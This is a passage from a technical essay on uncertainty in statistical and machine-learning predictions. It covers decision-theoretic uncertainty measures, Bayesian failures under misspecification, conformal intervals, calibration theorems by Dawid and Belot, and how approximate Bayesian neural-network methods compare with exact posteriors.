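In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that the underlying problem is that researchers use two words for too many things. They use "aleatoric" for the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, and the average entropy over the posterior. They use "epistemic" both for mutual information and for how much predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. These last two can be very different, because mutual information only estimates that fall, using the model's own predictions of future data.

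The error can be large, for example after a fair coin has landed heads once. With a uniform prior, the probability of another head is 2/3, and the entropy of the prediction is 0.92 bits. The mutual information is 0.20 bits, so the model's estimate of the entropy with unlimited data is 0.72 bits. But the coin is fair, so unlimited data would bring the prediction to one half and raise the entropy to 1 bit, which makes the true reduction −0.08 bits.

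Their replacement starts from a decision. Let $z$ be the unknown outcome, $a$ an action and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking that action when the outcome is $z$. The uncertainty of a prediction $p_n$, made from $n$ observations, is the expected loss of the best available action, calculated under that same prediction:

$$h[p_n]=\min_a\ \mathbb E_{z\sim p_n}\bigl[\ell(a,z)\bigr]$$

If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean and $h$ is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the outcome, $h$ is the entropy. Whether to use variance or entropy therefore depends on what the prediction is for.

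Other losses lead to other measures, and some of these do depend on the sample size. Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, consider estimates of a failure probability when an error in one direction brings a larger loss than an error in the other. Suppose the prior is uniform and 1 component in 2 has failed, or 50 in 100. The posterior mean is one half in both cases. If the loss from underestimating the failure probability is 19 times the loss from overestimating it by the same amount, the best estimate is the 95th percentile of the posterior, which is 0.86 after two components and 0.58 after a hundred.

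For the part of the uncertainty that more data can remove, Bickford Smith and colleagues use the expected reduction in $h$ from $m$ new observations:

$$h[p_n]-\mathbb E\bigl[h[p_{n+m}]\bigr]$$

The expected reduction in uncertainty is an average over the data that the real process would produce, so it depends on which data someone plans to collect. Letting $m$ grow without limit splits the present uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part, and the definition works for any learning method, Bayesian or not. But nobody knows the real process in advance, so in practice the model has to simulate the new data, which brings back the error in the coin example. The paper therefore recommends estimating the reduction for a realistic amount of new data instead of an infinite amount.

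In the same framework, a model's uncertainty $h[p_n]$ is its own estimate of the loss it will incur. Let $a^*$ be the best action under $p_n$. If $\theta$ were the true parameter, the expected loss of $a^*$ would be its average loss over outcomes drawn from $p(z\mid\theta)$. Averaging that over the posterior gives the expected loss under $p_n$, which is $h[p_n]$. This is the best estimate of the loss in terms of squared error if the model's beliefs are right, but it is not guaranteed to be accurate.

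For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads three times in a row. With a uniform prior, the predicted probability of another head is 0.8. The entropy of this prediction, which is the model's estimate of its expected log loss, is 0.72 bits, but the actual expected loss is 1.32 bits. The estimate can also be too high. Bickford Smith and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to two points on an S-shaped curve, at equal distances on either side of its centre. At the centre, the prediction happens to be exactly right, so the actual expected squared error is only the noise variance of 0.01, but the model's estimate is 0.97. In both examples, the model family contains the truth or comes very close to it, and the calculation is exact. The estimates are wrong because the data is limited, which is when people most want to rely on them. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone is "not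 a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model", and that outside tests are essential.

### Choosing what to observe next

Mutual information still works well for choosing which examples to label, which is what Houlsby and colleagues originally had in mind. This is easier than measuring ignorance because the scores only have to put the candidates in a useful order. An error that affects all the scores equally doesn't change that order.

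Someone who always labels the example with the highest total entropy will keep choosing photographs so blurred that nobody could identify them. Choosing by mutual information also avoids this mistake, because the mutual information of such photographs is close to zero once the model has learned that they are ambiguous. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, choosing by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was usually the better estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would eventually fall.

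Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that the eventual reduction in predictive entropy is the wrong target, because people normally label a few examples at a time. The relevant quantity is then how much they will learn about the parameters from the next label, and mutual information estimates this more accurately. After one head from a fair coin, the mutual information is 0.20 bits. Another toss of that coin actually reduces the entropy of the posterior by 0.12 bits on average, whereas the eventual reduction in predictive entropy is −0.08 bits (an increase). The estimate is too high in both cases but much closer to the gain from one toss. The researchers found the same pattern in simulations with coins and with normally distributed data, though they don't claim that it holds everywhere.

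Learning about the parameters isn't always the best goal, since some parameters may hardly affect the predictions that matter. An alternative is to choose the example whose label would reveal most about the outcomes at the inputs of interest. Bickford Smith and colleagues say this can work better than choosing examples for what they reveal about the parameters, though that is still often better than choosing at random.

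## How a Bayesian prediction can be narrow and wrong

Every measure of uncertainty discussed so far comes from a model's own prior and likelihood. If either is badly wrong, a prediction can be both narrow and far from the truth, even when the calculation is exact. (Approximate computation adds errors of its own, but none of the examples below involves any.)

### A confident prior

Suppose the true mean of a series of measurements is 3 and the noise variance is 1. The first measurement is exactly 3, and two analysts predict the second. Both start from a normal prior centred on zero, but one chooses a variance of 0.01 and the other a variance of 100.

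Precision is one divided by the variance, and for normal distributions the precisions of the prior and the data add up. The confident analyst's posterior has precision $100+1=101$ and mean $3/101$. The other analyst's has precision $0.01+1=1.01$ and mean $3/1.01$. Adding the noise variance gives the predictions:

| Prior variance | Posterior mean | Epistemic variance | 95% interval for the next measurement | Chance that the next measurement falls inside |
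|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0099 | −1.9 to 2.0 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.97 | 0.99 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 99% |

Both analysts have the same data and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but their epistemic variances differ by a factor of 100. At this sample size, the prior largely determines the width. The confident prior would be the better choice if the true mean were close to zero, because it would give a shorter interval in the right place. But the analyst can't tell from the interval whether the true mean is close to zero.

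More data eventually corrects the mistake, but slowly, because the confident prior has the same weight as 100 measurements averaging zero. If the real measurements keep averaging 3, the confident analyst's interval contains 68% of new measurements after 100 observations and 94% after 1,000. The two epistemic variances differ by a factor of two after 100 observations and by 10% after 1,000.

A simulation can't reveal this problem if it draws the true parameter from the prior. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a section of the user's guide to the statistical programming language Stan, explains that posterior intervals have the right coverage in such a simulation. Both analysts would pass this test, which is useful for finding errors in the computation but assumes the prior is right.

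### Fixing a Gaussian process's kernel settings

When a modeller fixes a Gaussian process's kernel settings at their best estimates, the width of the prediction leaves out the uncertainty about those settings. To see what is missing, write $\psi$ for the settings (the length-scale, the overall scale of the function and the noise level) and apply the law of total variance to the function value $f_*$ at a new input:

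$$\mathrm{Var}(f_*\mid D)=\mathbb E_{\psi\mid D}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f_*\mid D,\psi)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}_{\psi\mid D}\bigl(\mathbb E[f_*\mid D,\psi]\bigr).$$

Fixing $\psi$ removes the last term, which measures how much the predictions from different plausible settings disagree. It also replaces the average in the first term with the variance at a single setting.

The effect on coverage can be calculated exactly when only the overall scale is unknown. Suppose the $n$ observations are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $s^2C$, where $C$ is known and includes the noise. The most probable value of $s^2$ given the data is $\hat s^2=y^{\top}C^{-1}y/n$. The error in predicting a new measurement is normal, independent of $\hat s^2$, and has variance proportional to $s^2$. The error divided by its estimated standard deviation therefore follows a Student's t distribution with $n$ degrees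 of freedom, by the same argument as for measurements with unknown noise.

An interval of 1.96 estimated standard deviations on each side contains 86% of outcomes with three observations, 89% with five and 92% with ten. Averaging over the variance $s^2$, with a prior proportional to $1/s^2$, replaces 1.96 with 3.18, 2.57 and 2.23 respectively, which restores exact 95% coverage.

An unknown length-scale can matter even more. Take the earlier example of a single observation at $x=0$ with noise variance 0.1, and suppose that its value is 2. Its variance is 1.1 (the prior variance of 1 plus the noise) whatever the length-scale, so the data gives no reason to prefer one length-scale to another. If 1 and 3 were equally plausible beforehand, they still are. The predictions for the function at $x=2$ are then:

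| Length-scale | Predicted value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Average over both | 0.85 | 1.07 |

The averaged prediction has a greater variance than either individual prediction because it includes 0.37 from the disagreement between the two. A modeller who used only a length-scale of 3 would report a standard deviation of 0.65 instead of 1.03.

Averaging over length-scales doesn't widen every prediction. If the observed value had been 0, both length-scales would predict 0, and the averaged variance would be 0.70, less than the 0.98 for a length-scale of 1. Averaging also covers only the kernels the modeller considered. If the true function has a sudden jump and every candidate kernel is smooth, averaging won't put the jump into the prediction.

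### A straight line fitted to a curve

Unlike the models in the examples so far, a misspecified model has no correct parameter value. More data may then make the width of its predictions a less reliable sign of their accuracy.

Suppose $y=x^2$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. A modeller fits a straight line with an unknown noise level to observations at inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over this range, the covariance between $x$ and $x^2$ and the variance of $x$ are both 1/12, so the best line has slope 1. The averages of $x$ and $x^2$ are 1/2 and 1/3, so its intercept is −1/6. The average squared gap between the line and the curve is 1/180. The model can represent this gap only as noise, so with unlimited data its estimate of the noise variance is $0.01+1/180\approx0.0156$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.125.

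At $x=2$ the model then predicts $1.83\pm0.24$ with 95% probability, but the true mean there is 4. With ten observations, the interval extends about 0.6 on each side. This falls to 0.28 with a hundred and 0.25 with a thousand, but the centre stays about 2.17 too low, so none of these intervals includes the true mean.

Here is how the model's 95% intervals perform at different inputs, again with unlimited data:

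| Input $x$ | Predicted mean | True mean | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 78% |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 37% |
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.44 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 4 | 0% |

Coverage averages 95% over inputs between 0 and 1, so a modeller who tested the intervals on new data from that range would find nothing wrong with the overall figure. However, coverage falls to 5% at $x=1.2$.

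### Why the posterior settles on the least bad parameter

The posterior behaves like this in general, because Bayes' rule only compares parameter values with one another. As before, let $K(\theta)$ be the Kullback-Leibler loss from using $\theta$. For two values $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the law of large numbers implies that

$$\frac1n\log\frac{p(D\mid\theta_1)}{p(D\mid\theta_2)}\;\longrightarrow\;K(\theta_2)-K(\theta_1).$$

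Therefore, if $\theta_1$ has a slightly smaller loss, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with $n$, whether that loss is zero or very large. The posterior concentrates on the value $\theta^*$ with the smallest loss, so the epistemic uncertainty goes to zero while the error remains. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves this for very general models, including priors over whole functions. The speed of concentration depends on how much prior probability lies near the best available distribution and on how complex the model is.

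Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, also work out the shape of the posterior in ordinary parametric models. It is approximately normal with covariance $V^{-1}/n$, where $V$ is the curvature of $K$ at $\theta^*$. But over repeated datasets, the maximum-likelihood estimate at its centre varies with a different covariance:

$$\frac1n\,V^{-1}JV^{-1}$$

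Here $J$ is the covariance matrix of the gradient of one observation's log-likelihood at $\theta^*$. If the model is correct, $J=V$ and the two covariances are equal. If the model is wrong, Bayesian intervals can have the wrong width even as intervals for $\theta^*$, the model's best parameter value. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) proves versions of this theorem without the usual smoothness conditions, for models with concave log-likelihoods.

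In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes that measurements have variance 1 when their true variance is $\sigma^2$. The posterior then centres on the right mean, but its 95% interval extends $1.96/\sqrt n$ on each side when it should extend $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the true standard deviation is 2, the interval contains the mean 67% of the time, however large $n$ is. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is too wide and contains the mean 99.99% of the time. The coverage of predictive intervals for the next measurement approaches the same percentages as $n$ grows.

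The posterior can also become confident when two parameter values are equally bad. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. A split of 55 heads and 45 tails is ordinary for a fair coin, but it gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of 75%. About three quarters of all 100-toss sequences give odds of at least 81 to 1 for one value or the other. The model then gives heads a probability close to 25% or 75%, with almost no epistemic uncertainty, and it may later switch from one to the other.

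Some misspecifications do less damage. In their 2006 paper, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that Bayesian regression with normal noise can still learn the correct regression function when the real noise isn't normal. The predictions are then centred correctly, though their intervals may be wrong. Excluding the correct function, as the straight-line model does, is much worse.

Haußmann and colleagues classify this kind of error as systematic because more data would not reduce it. They also count it as epistemic because better assumptions would reduce it, but the epistemic term in the variance split does not include it.

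### Checking the model against data

One remedy is a predictive check. The modeller draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from each, and compares a summary of the simulated data with the same summary of the real data. A large difference means the model has probably missed something.

For the straight-line model, a good summary is the curvature, measured by fitting a squared term. With forty observations, the curvature of the real data would typically be almost four standard deviations from the average in the simulated datasets. Overall coverage would still be the correct 95%, so the modeller has to choose a summary that would reveal the particular mistake. No check on data with inputs between 0 and 1 could distinguish a relationship that is straight everywhere from one that starts to bend at $x=1$.

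The analyst with the confident prior would have noticed the problem by running a similar check before updating. That analyst's prediction for the first measurement had mean 0 and variance 1.01, so a value at least as far from zero as 3 had a probability of only 0.3%. The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that scientists should build a series of Bayesian models, test each one in this way, and replace those that fail. Dawid agrees with the general idea in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), but points out that Bayes' rule does not justify throwing the model away after a surprise, and that the replacement is not guaranteed to perform any better.

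### Richer models

Another remedy is to allow more possible curves from the start. With a hundred observations, the straight line predicts about $1.83\pm0.28$ at $x=2$. Adding a squared term, with flat priors and known noise, moves the prediction to 4 on average, with a 95% half-width of 0.6. Adding a cubed term as well increases the half-width to 3.3. In the middle of the data, the models with squared and cubed terms give predictions of almost the same width.

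The richer models give more reasonable predictions at $x=2$, but the modeller still has to decide where to stop adding terms. The choice between a squared and a cubed term changes the half-width there by a factor of more than five, and the data may provide little evidence for either. A prior that favours small coefficients would narrow the prediction again, and the result would then depend on how small the modeller expected them to be.

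A Bayesian model can converge on a wrong answer even when it includes the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) describes results that David Freedman published in 1963 about repeated trials with a fixed but unknown probability for each outcome. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, the posterior converges on the truth whenever the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. This condition isn't enough if the number of outcomes is infinite. For any two hypotheses, some prior then meets the condition at the first, but its posterior concentrates on the second even when the first is true. Freedman also found priors whose posteriors always converge on the truth in the infinite case, so the failure is avoidable.

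### Tempered posteriors

A modeller who doubts the likelihood can give it less weight by raising it to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\propto p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta)$$

This is a tempered posterior. In a normal model with known noise, it treats $n$ observations as if there were only $\eta n$, so the posterior is wider. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated regression data in which about half the points had no noise, while the model assumed equal noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayesian averaging gave too much weight to overly complex models and predicted badly. Tempering largely fixed this when they chose $\eta$ by how well the posterior predicted each successive observation.

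Tempering works well if the main problem is that the posterior narrows too fast. When the true standard deviation is 2 and the model assumes 1, setting $\eta=1/4$ gives the interval for the mean exactly the right width. But the model still predicts individual measurements with a noise variance of 1, so coverage for the next measurement stays at about 67%.

Tempering helps the straight line even less, because it widens the range of plausible lines without adding any curves. For the 95% interval at $x=2$ to reach the true value of 4, $\eta$ would have to be so small that the entire dataset counted as about a third of one observation. The predictions between 0 and 1 would then be too wide to be useful.

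### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee that doesn't require a correct model. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version for class labels, and the steps for numerical outcomes are similar. The modeller fits any model to part of the data and sets aside another $n$ observations. For each of these, the modeller records a score, such as the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome. For 95% coverage, the modeller ranks the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up. The interval for a new case extends by that score on each side of the prediction.

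This works if the $n$ cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. With 99 cases set aside, the interval extends by the 95th smallest score, and the new score has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than that. This holds whatever the true distribution is, so a bad model gives wide intervals instead of low coverage.

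The guarantee is less useful when data is scarce. With fewer than 19 cases set aside, the required rank is greater than $n$, so a 95% interval has to be infinitely wide. Even with more cases, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Hullman and colleagues note that the actual coverage for any particular set typically differs from 95% by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

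The conformal coverage guarantee is also an average over new cases. No method can guarantee coverage at each individual input without assumptions about the distribution, and Hullman and colleagues criticise applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. For the straight-line model, the conformal interval is the line plus or minus 0.24, almost the same as the Bayesian one. It covers 95% of new cases over the range from 0 to 1, but only 78% at either end.

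A new case at $x=2$ isn't exchangeable with cases between 0 and 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. The conformal interval is $1.83\pm0.24$, which is just as wrong as the Bayesian interval. Some versions of the method reweight the old cases to match the new ones, which requires knowing how the inputs have changed. Others widen the intervals after they start to miss, which helps only with later predictions.

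### Dawid's theorem

All these remedies involve assessing the model without assuming it is correct. Someone whose probabilities are Bayesian throughout can't do this, because a theorem in Dawid's paper shows that they must be certain their predictions will be calibrated in the long run.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain for each following day and learns each day whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from a single probability distribution, conditioned on what has happened so far. Days can be selected by any rule that uses only information available before each day's outcome, such as selecting all days with a forecast close to 30%. Dawid proved that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must give probability one to the difference between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast on the selected days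 shrinking to zero.

The main idea of the proof is that forecast errors average out. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q_i$ be the forecast. By definition, $q_i$ is the forecaster's expected value of $Y_i$ given everything known the day before, so the error $Y_i-q_i$ has expected value zero whatever the earlier errors were. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has variance at most 1/4. The average error over $k$ selected days has variance at most $1/(4k)$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. Dawid uses a stronger convergence theorem to show that the average error itself goes to zero with probability one.

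The expected values in this argument all come from the forecaster's own distribution, so the argument doesn't show that the forecasts will match the actual weather. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, gives the example of a coherent person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

Dawid found the conclusion disturbing. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and the temperature is above the median on 80 of the first 100 days. The forecaster considered each result an independent fair coin flip, and so gave this record a probability of less than one in a billion. Coherence still requires the forecaster to give the next temperature an even chance of being above its median. In Dawid's words, the forecaster must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated". Adjusting the next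 forecast because of the bad record would be incoherent, since the forecast was already supposed to take the record into account.

Forecasts can also look calibrated on one set of days and still be seriously wrong. Suppose that each day's weather has a 90% chance of being the same as the day before, but a forecaster treats the days as independent and uses Laplace's rule of succession. After many days, the forecasts approach 50% and the forecaster has almost no epistemic uncertainty left. The forecasts look calibrated because it rains on half of all days, but it rains on 90% of the days that follow a rainy day. Dawid suggests checking calibration on days selected in this way to expose such errors.

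### Belot's charge of immodesty

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could stay calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. In a simple version of the argument, it snows whenever the forecast probability of snow is below one half and stays dry otherwise, so the forecasts are miscalibrated.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* strengthens this result. Imagine two players who build an infinite weather record by taking turns to add a finite block of days. One player can always ruin the forecaster's calibration by adding, on each turn, days on which the weather contradicts the forecast until the average error on one type of day is at least 0.25. The other player can add any number of well-forecast days in between, but the average error will still reach 0.25 infinitely often. In topology, a set of sequences that one player can always avoid in such a game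 is called meagre, and mathematicians often treat meagre sets as negligible. The set of records for which a forecaster is calibrated is therefore meagre, but a Bayesian forecaster gives it probability one.

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot makes the same objection to certainty about finding the truth. Suppose someone sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to judge whether the number is rational. Any finite string of digits could be the start of a rational or an irrational number. If no finite number of digits would settle the person's mind for good, some sequence will keep changing it forever. That sequence follows the digits of a rational number until the person thinks the number is probably rational, then departs from the pattern until they think it probably isn't, and so on. No method can settle on the right answer for every sequence,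 yet Bayesians must give probability zero to meeting one on which they fail. Belot argues that this rules out a reasonable form of modesty.

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) argues that Belot's topological standard itself requires extreme opinions about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. For a coin, the sequences in which the frequency of heads settles down to any limit form a meagre set. Someone who based their beliefs on Belot's sense of "typical" would therefore expect the frequency never to settle down, which is a strange thing to expect of a coin. The objection weakens Belot's claim that failure is typical, but failure is still possible, and the Bayesian still gives it probability zero.

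Elga (2015) points out in *Bayesian humility* that the convergence theorems assume countable additivity, which means that for an infinite list of events that can't happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. This rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each ticket has probability zero but some ticket is certain to win. Some Bayesians require additivity only for finite lists of events. They can allow such a lottery and can also doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

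Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, argue that this is a poor kind of modesty. With some of these priors, the posterior has a positive probability of approaching certainty in a false hypothesis. The person can't tell this apart from approaching certainty in a true one, and will make the same decisions in both cases. Admitting the risk beforehand doesn't change any later forecast. *For Bayesians Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* instead takes Belot's argument as a reason to represent a person's opinion by a set of probability distributions, since the charge doesn't apply straightforwardly to people whose opinions take that form.

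Simon Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), replies that much of the problem goes away if we consider a large but finite number of observations. This is the most useful reply for someone deciding whether to trust a prediction, because nobody has infinitely many observations. A Bayesian can be certain that their predictions will converge to the truth and still expect them to be wrong for a long time. With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, the expected squared error, calculated before the first toss, of the prediction after $n$ tosses is $1/(6(n+2))$. The typical error is about 0.12 after ten tosses, 0.04 after a hundred and 0.013 after a thousand.

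These figures depend on the tosses being independent and their probability never changing. When the same forecaster applies the model to weather that usually repeats from one day to the next, the expected error after a thousand days is still 0.013, but the actual error is about 0.4 every day.

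## Simulations that compare neural networks with the exact Bayesian answer

The failures described so far happened even with exact calculations. Approximating a neural network's posterior adds further errors, which researchers can measure in small simulations. With little data and few weights, a slow method gets very close to the exact Bayesian prediction, so researchers can compare faster approximations with its results.

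### Why networks need approximations

In linear regression with known noise, the log posterior is quadratic in the coefficients, so the posterior is normal and the predictive variance has a formula. A neural network multiplies weights from different layers together and passes the results through nonlinear functions, so its log posterior is not quadratic and the average over the posterior has no formula. Computing that average on a grid is also infeasible. A network with one input and a single layer of 50 hidden units has 151 weights, counting the constant terms, so a grid with ten values for each weight would have $10^{151}$ points.

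The usual reference method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the posterior by simulating a ball rolling over a landscape. The ball's position is the list of weights and the height of the ground is minus the log posterior, so plausible weights lie in the valleys. The method gives the ball a random push, uses the slope of the ground to calculate its path, and proposes the end point as the next draw. It sometimes rejects the proposal to correct for numerical errors in the path. With enough repetitions, the draws approach the exact posterior. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes this family of sampling methods as the gold standard, but notes that they require a lot of computation.

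Very wide networks can also be compared with a Gaussian process, whose predictive variance has an exact formula. If the weights have independent normal priors with variances inversely proportional to the width, the output is a sum of many small contributions, and its prior approaches a Gaussian process as the width grows.

### Four shortcuts

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own normal distribution, independent of all the others. Call this approximation $q(\theta)$. Training adjusts its means and variances to maximize

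$$\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(D\mid\theta)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. The whole expression equals $\log p(D)$ minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior. Since $\log p(D)$ doesn't depend on $q$, maximizing the expression minimizes that divergence.

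The independence assumption has a cost even in a straight-line model. For a normal posterior, the best mean-field approximation gives each weight the variance it would have if all the other weights were known. Suppose we fit a line, with noise variance 1 and flat priors, to one observation at each of $x=1$, $2$ and $3$. The intercept and slope have a correlation of −0.93 in the exact posterior, because raising one and lowering the other keeps the line near the data. The exact epistemic variance is $\frac13+\frac{(x-2)^2}{2}$, while the mean-field approximation gives $\frac13+\frac{x^2}{14}$:

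| Input $x$ | Exact epistemic variance | Mean-field epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 (middle of the data) | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 2.12 |

The mean-field variance is smallest at $x=0$, wherever the data is. It is a seventh of the exact Bayesian value there and nearly twice the exact value in the middle of the data.

Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, disables units at random during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction. Some researchers interpret it as variational inference with an unusual family of distributions. But the spread of its predictions need not depend on the amount of data. If a single weight $w$ multiplies the input $x$ and dropout removes it with probability $p$, the variance of the output is $p(1-p)w^2x^2$, which doesn't contain the number of data points $n$. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference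 in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier observation by Osband and colleagues that more data doesn't narrow dropout's predictions in linear models if the dropout rate and the regularization stay fixed.

The Laplace approximation starts from ordinary training, which finds the weights $\hat\theta$ with the highest posterior probability. It then replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and curvature. The linearised version also replaces the network with a function that is linear in the weights:

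$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\hat\theta}(x)+g(x)^{\top}(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $g(x)$ lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. This is linear regression with $g(x)$ as the features, so the predictive variance is again $\sigma^2+g(x_*)^{\top}S\,g(x_*)$, where $S$ is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights. This matrix keeps the correlations that the mean-field approximation drops. It has a row and a column for every weight, and the work of computing it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

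The fourth shortcut is the deep ensemble. Its training does not ensure that the disagreement between its networks matches the spread of a posterior, so only a test can show whether it does.

### A gap between two clusters of data

A simple test is to leave a gap in the data and see whether the predictions widen there. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) fitted a network with one layer of 50 hidden units to two separate clusters of noisy points from a sine wave, and gave it the true noise level. Under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the predictions were narrow at the clusters and wider between them. The linearised Laplace approximation reproduced this pattern, but the mean-field error bars were about the same size in the gap as at the data. Predictions from a variational approximation that allowed all the correlations widened in the gap but were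 slightly too wide at the data.

A larger experiment by Foong and colleagues used two inputs and added dropout and the Gaussian process reference. The 50 hidden units were ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable predictions, which is good evidence that both were close to the exact answer. Their predictions were much wider between the clusters of data than at them, while those from mean-field inference and dropout were as narrow between the clusters as at them.

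These comparisons need a carefully chosen prior. It is common to give every weight a normal prior with variance 1, whatever the size of the network. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this gives the function a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, which is far too large for data scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Foong and colleagues point out that a bad approximation to such a model might happen to give predictions with useful widths that have little to do with the exact Bayesian answer. To avoid this, they scaled the prior variances according to the number of units in each layer.

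### Why dropout cannot widen in the gap

For dropout in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a short proof shows that no training could have produced the right answer. Write $\psi(a)=\max(0,a)$ and

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b,$$

where each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If dropout affects only the hidden units, the functions $a_i$ are fixed and the output weights $w_i$ vary independently. The variances of independent terms add up:

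$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

The function $\psi(a)^2$ is zero for negative $a$ and $a^2$ for positive $a$, so it is convex (its graph never bends downwards). It stays convex when $a$ is replaced by $a_i(x)$, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is also convex. On any line segment, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the dropout variance is small at both clusters, it is therefore small everywhere between them.

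Convexity is a fault here because the references show that the network's exact variance rises in the gap. It would not be a fault for a straight-line model, whose exact variance is also convex.

Correlated weights can produce that rise. Take three hidden units that compute $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, and suppose the errors in their output weights always have the proportions 1, −2 and 1. Together, these errors add a multiple of a tent-shaped function that is 1 at $x=0$ and zero for $|x| \geq 1$. If this multiple has variance 1, the network's output has variance 1 at $x=0$ and variance 0 at $x=\pm1$, where the data might be. If the three weights keep their variances but vary independently, the variance at $x=1$ rises to 8. To reduce it to 0.01, the variance of the first weight has to be at most 0.0025. The variance at $x=0$ comes entirely from that weight, so it is also at most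 0.0025.

In mean-field inference the first-layer weights vary too, and the result is slightly weaker. Suppose inputs $p$ and $q$ lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and $r$ is a point on that line closer to the origin than either. Foong and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the variances at two such clusters are equal, the standard deviation between them can be at most 41% larger than at the clusters. The bound follows from the form of the approximation alone, so a better optimizer or a different prior can't remove it.

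### More layers

A second hidden layer removes these limits in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a network with two hidden layers, under either shortcut, can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as one likes. In their mean-field construction, one unit in the second layer computes the desired mean and passes it on almost unchanged. Another computes the square root $s(x)$ of the desired variance. Its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds nothing to the mean and $s(x)^2$ to the variance.

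In practice, training didn't find these solutions. The researchers compared each method's standard deviation with the Gaussian process's at 300 points along the line through the two clusters, for networks of different depths. Mean-field inference and dropout often gave values about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers didn't help. When the researchers started some networks from weights that already gave the right width in the gap, further training removed it, so the objective that variational inference maximizes is at least part of the cause.

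### Gaps in real datasets

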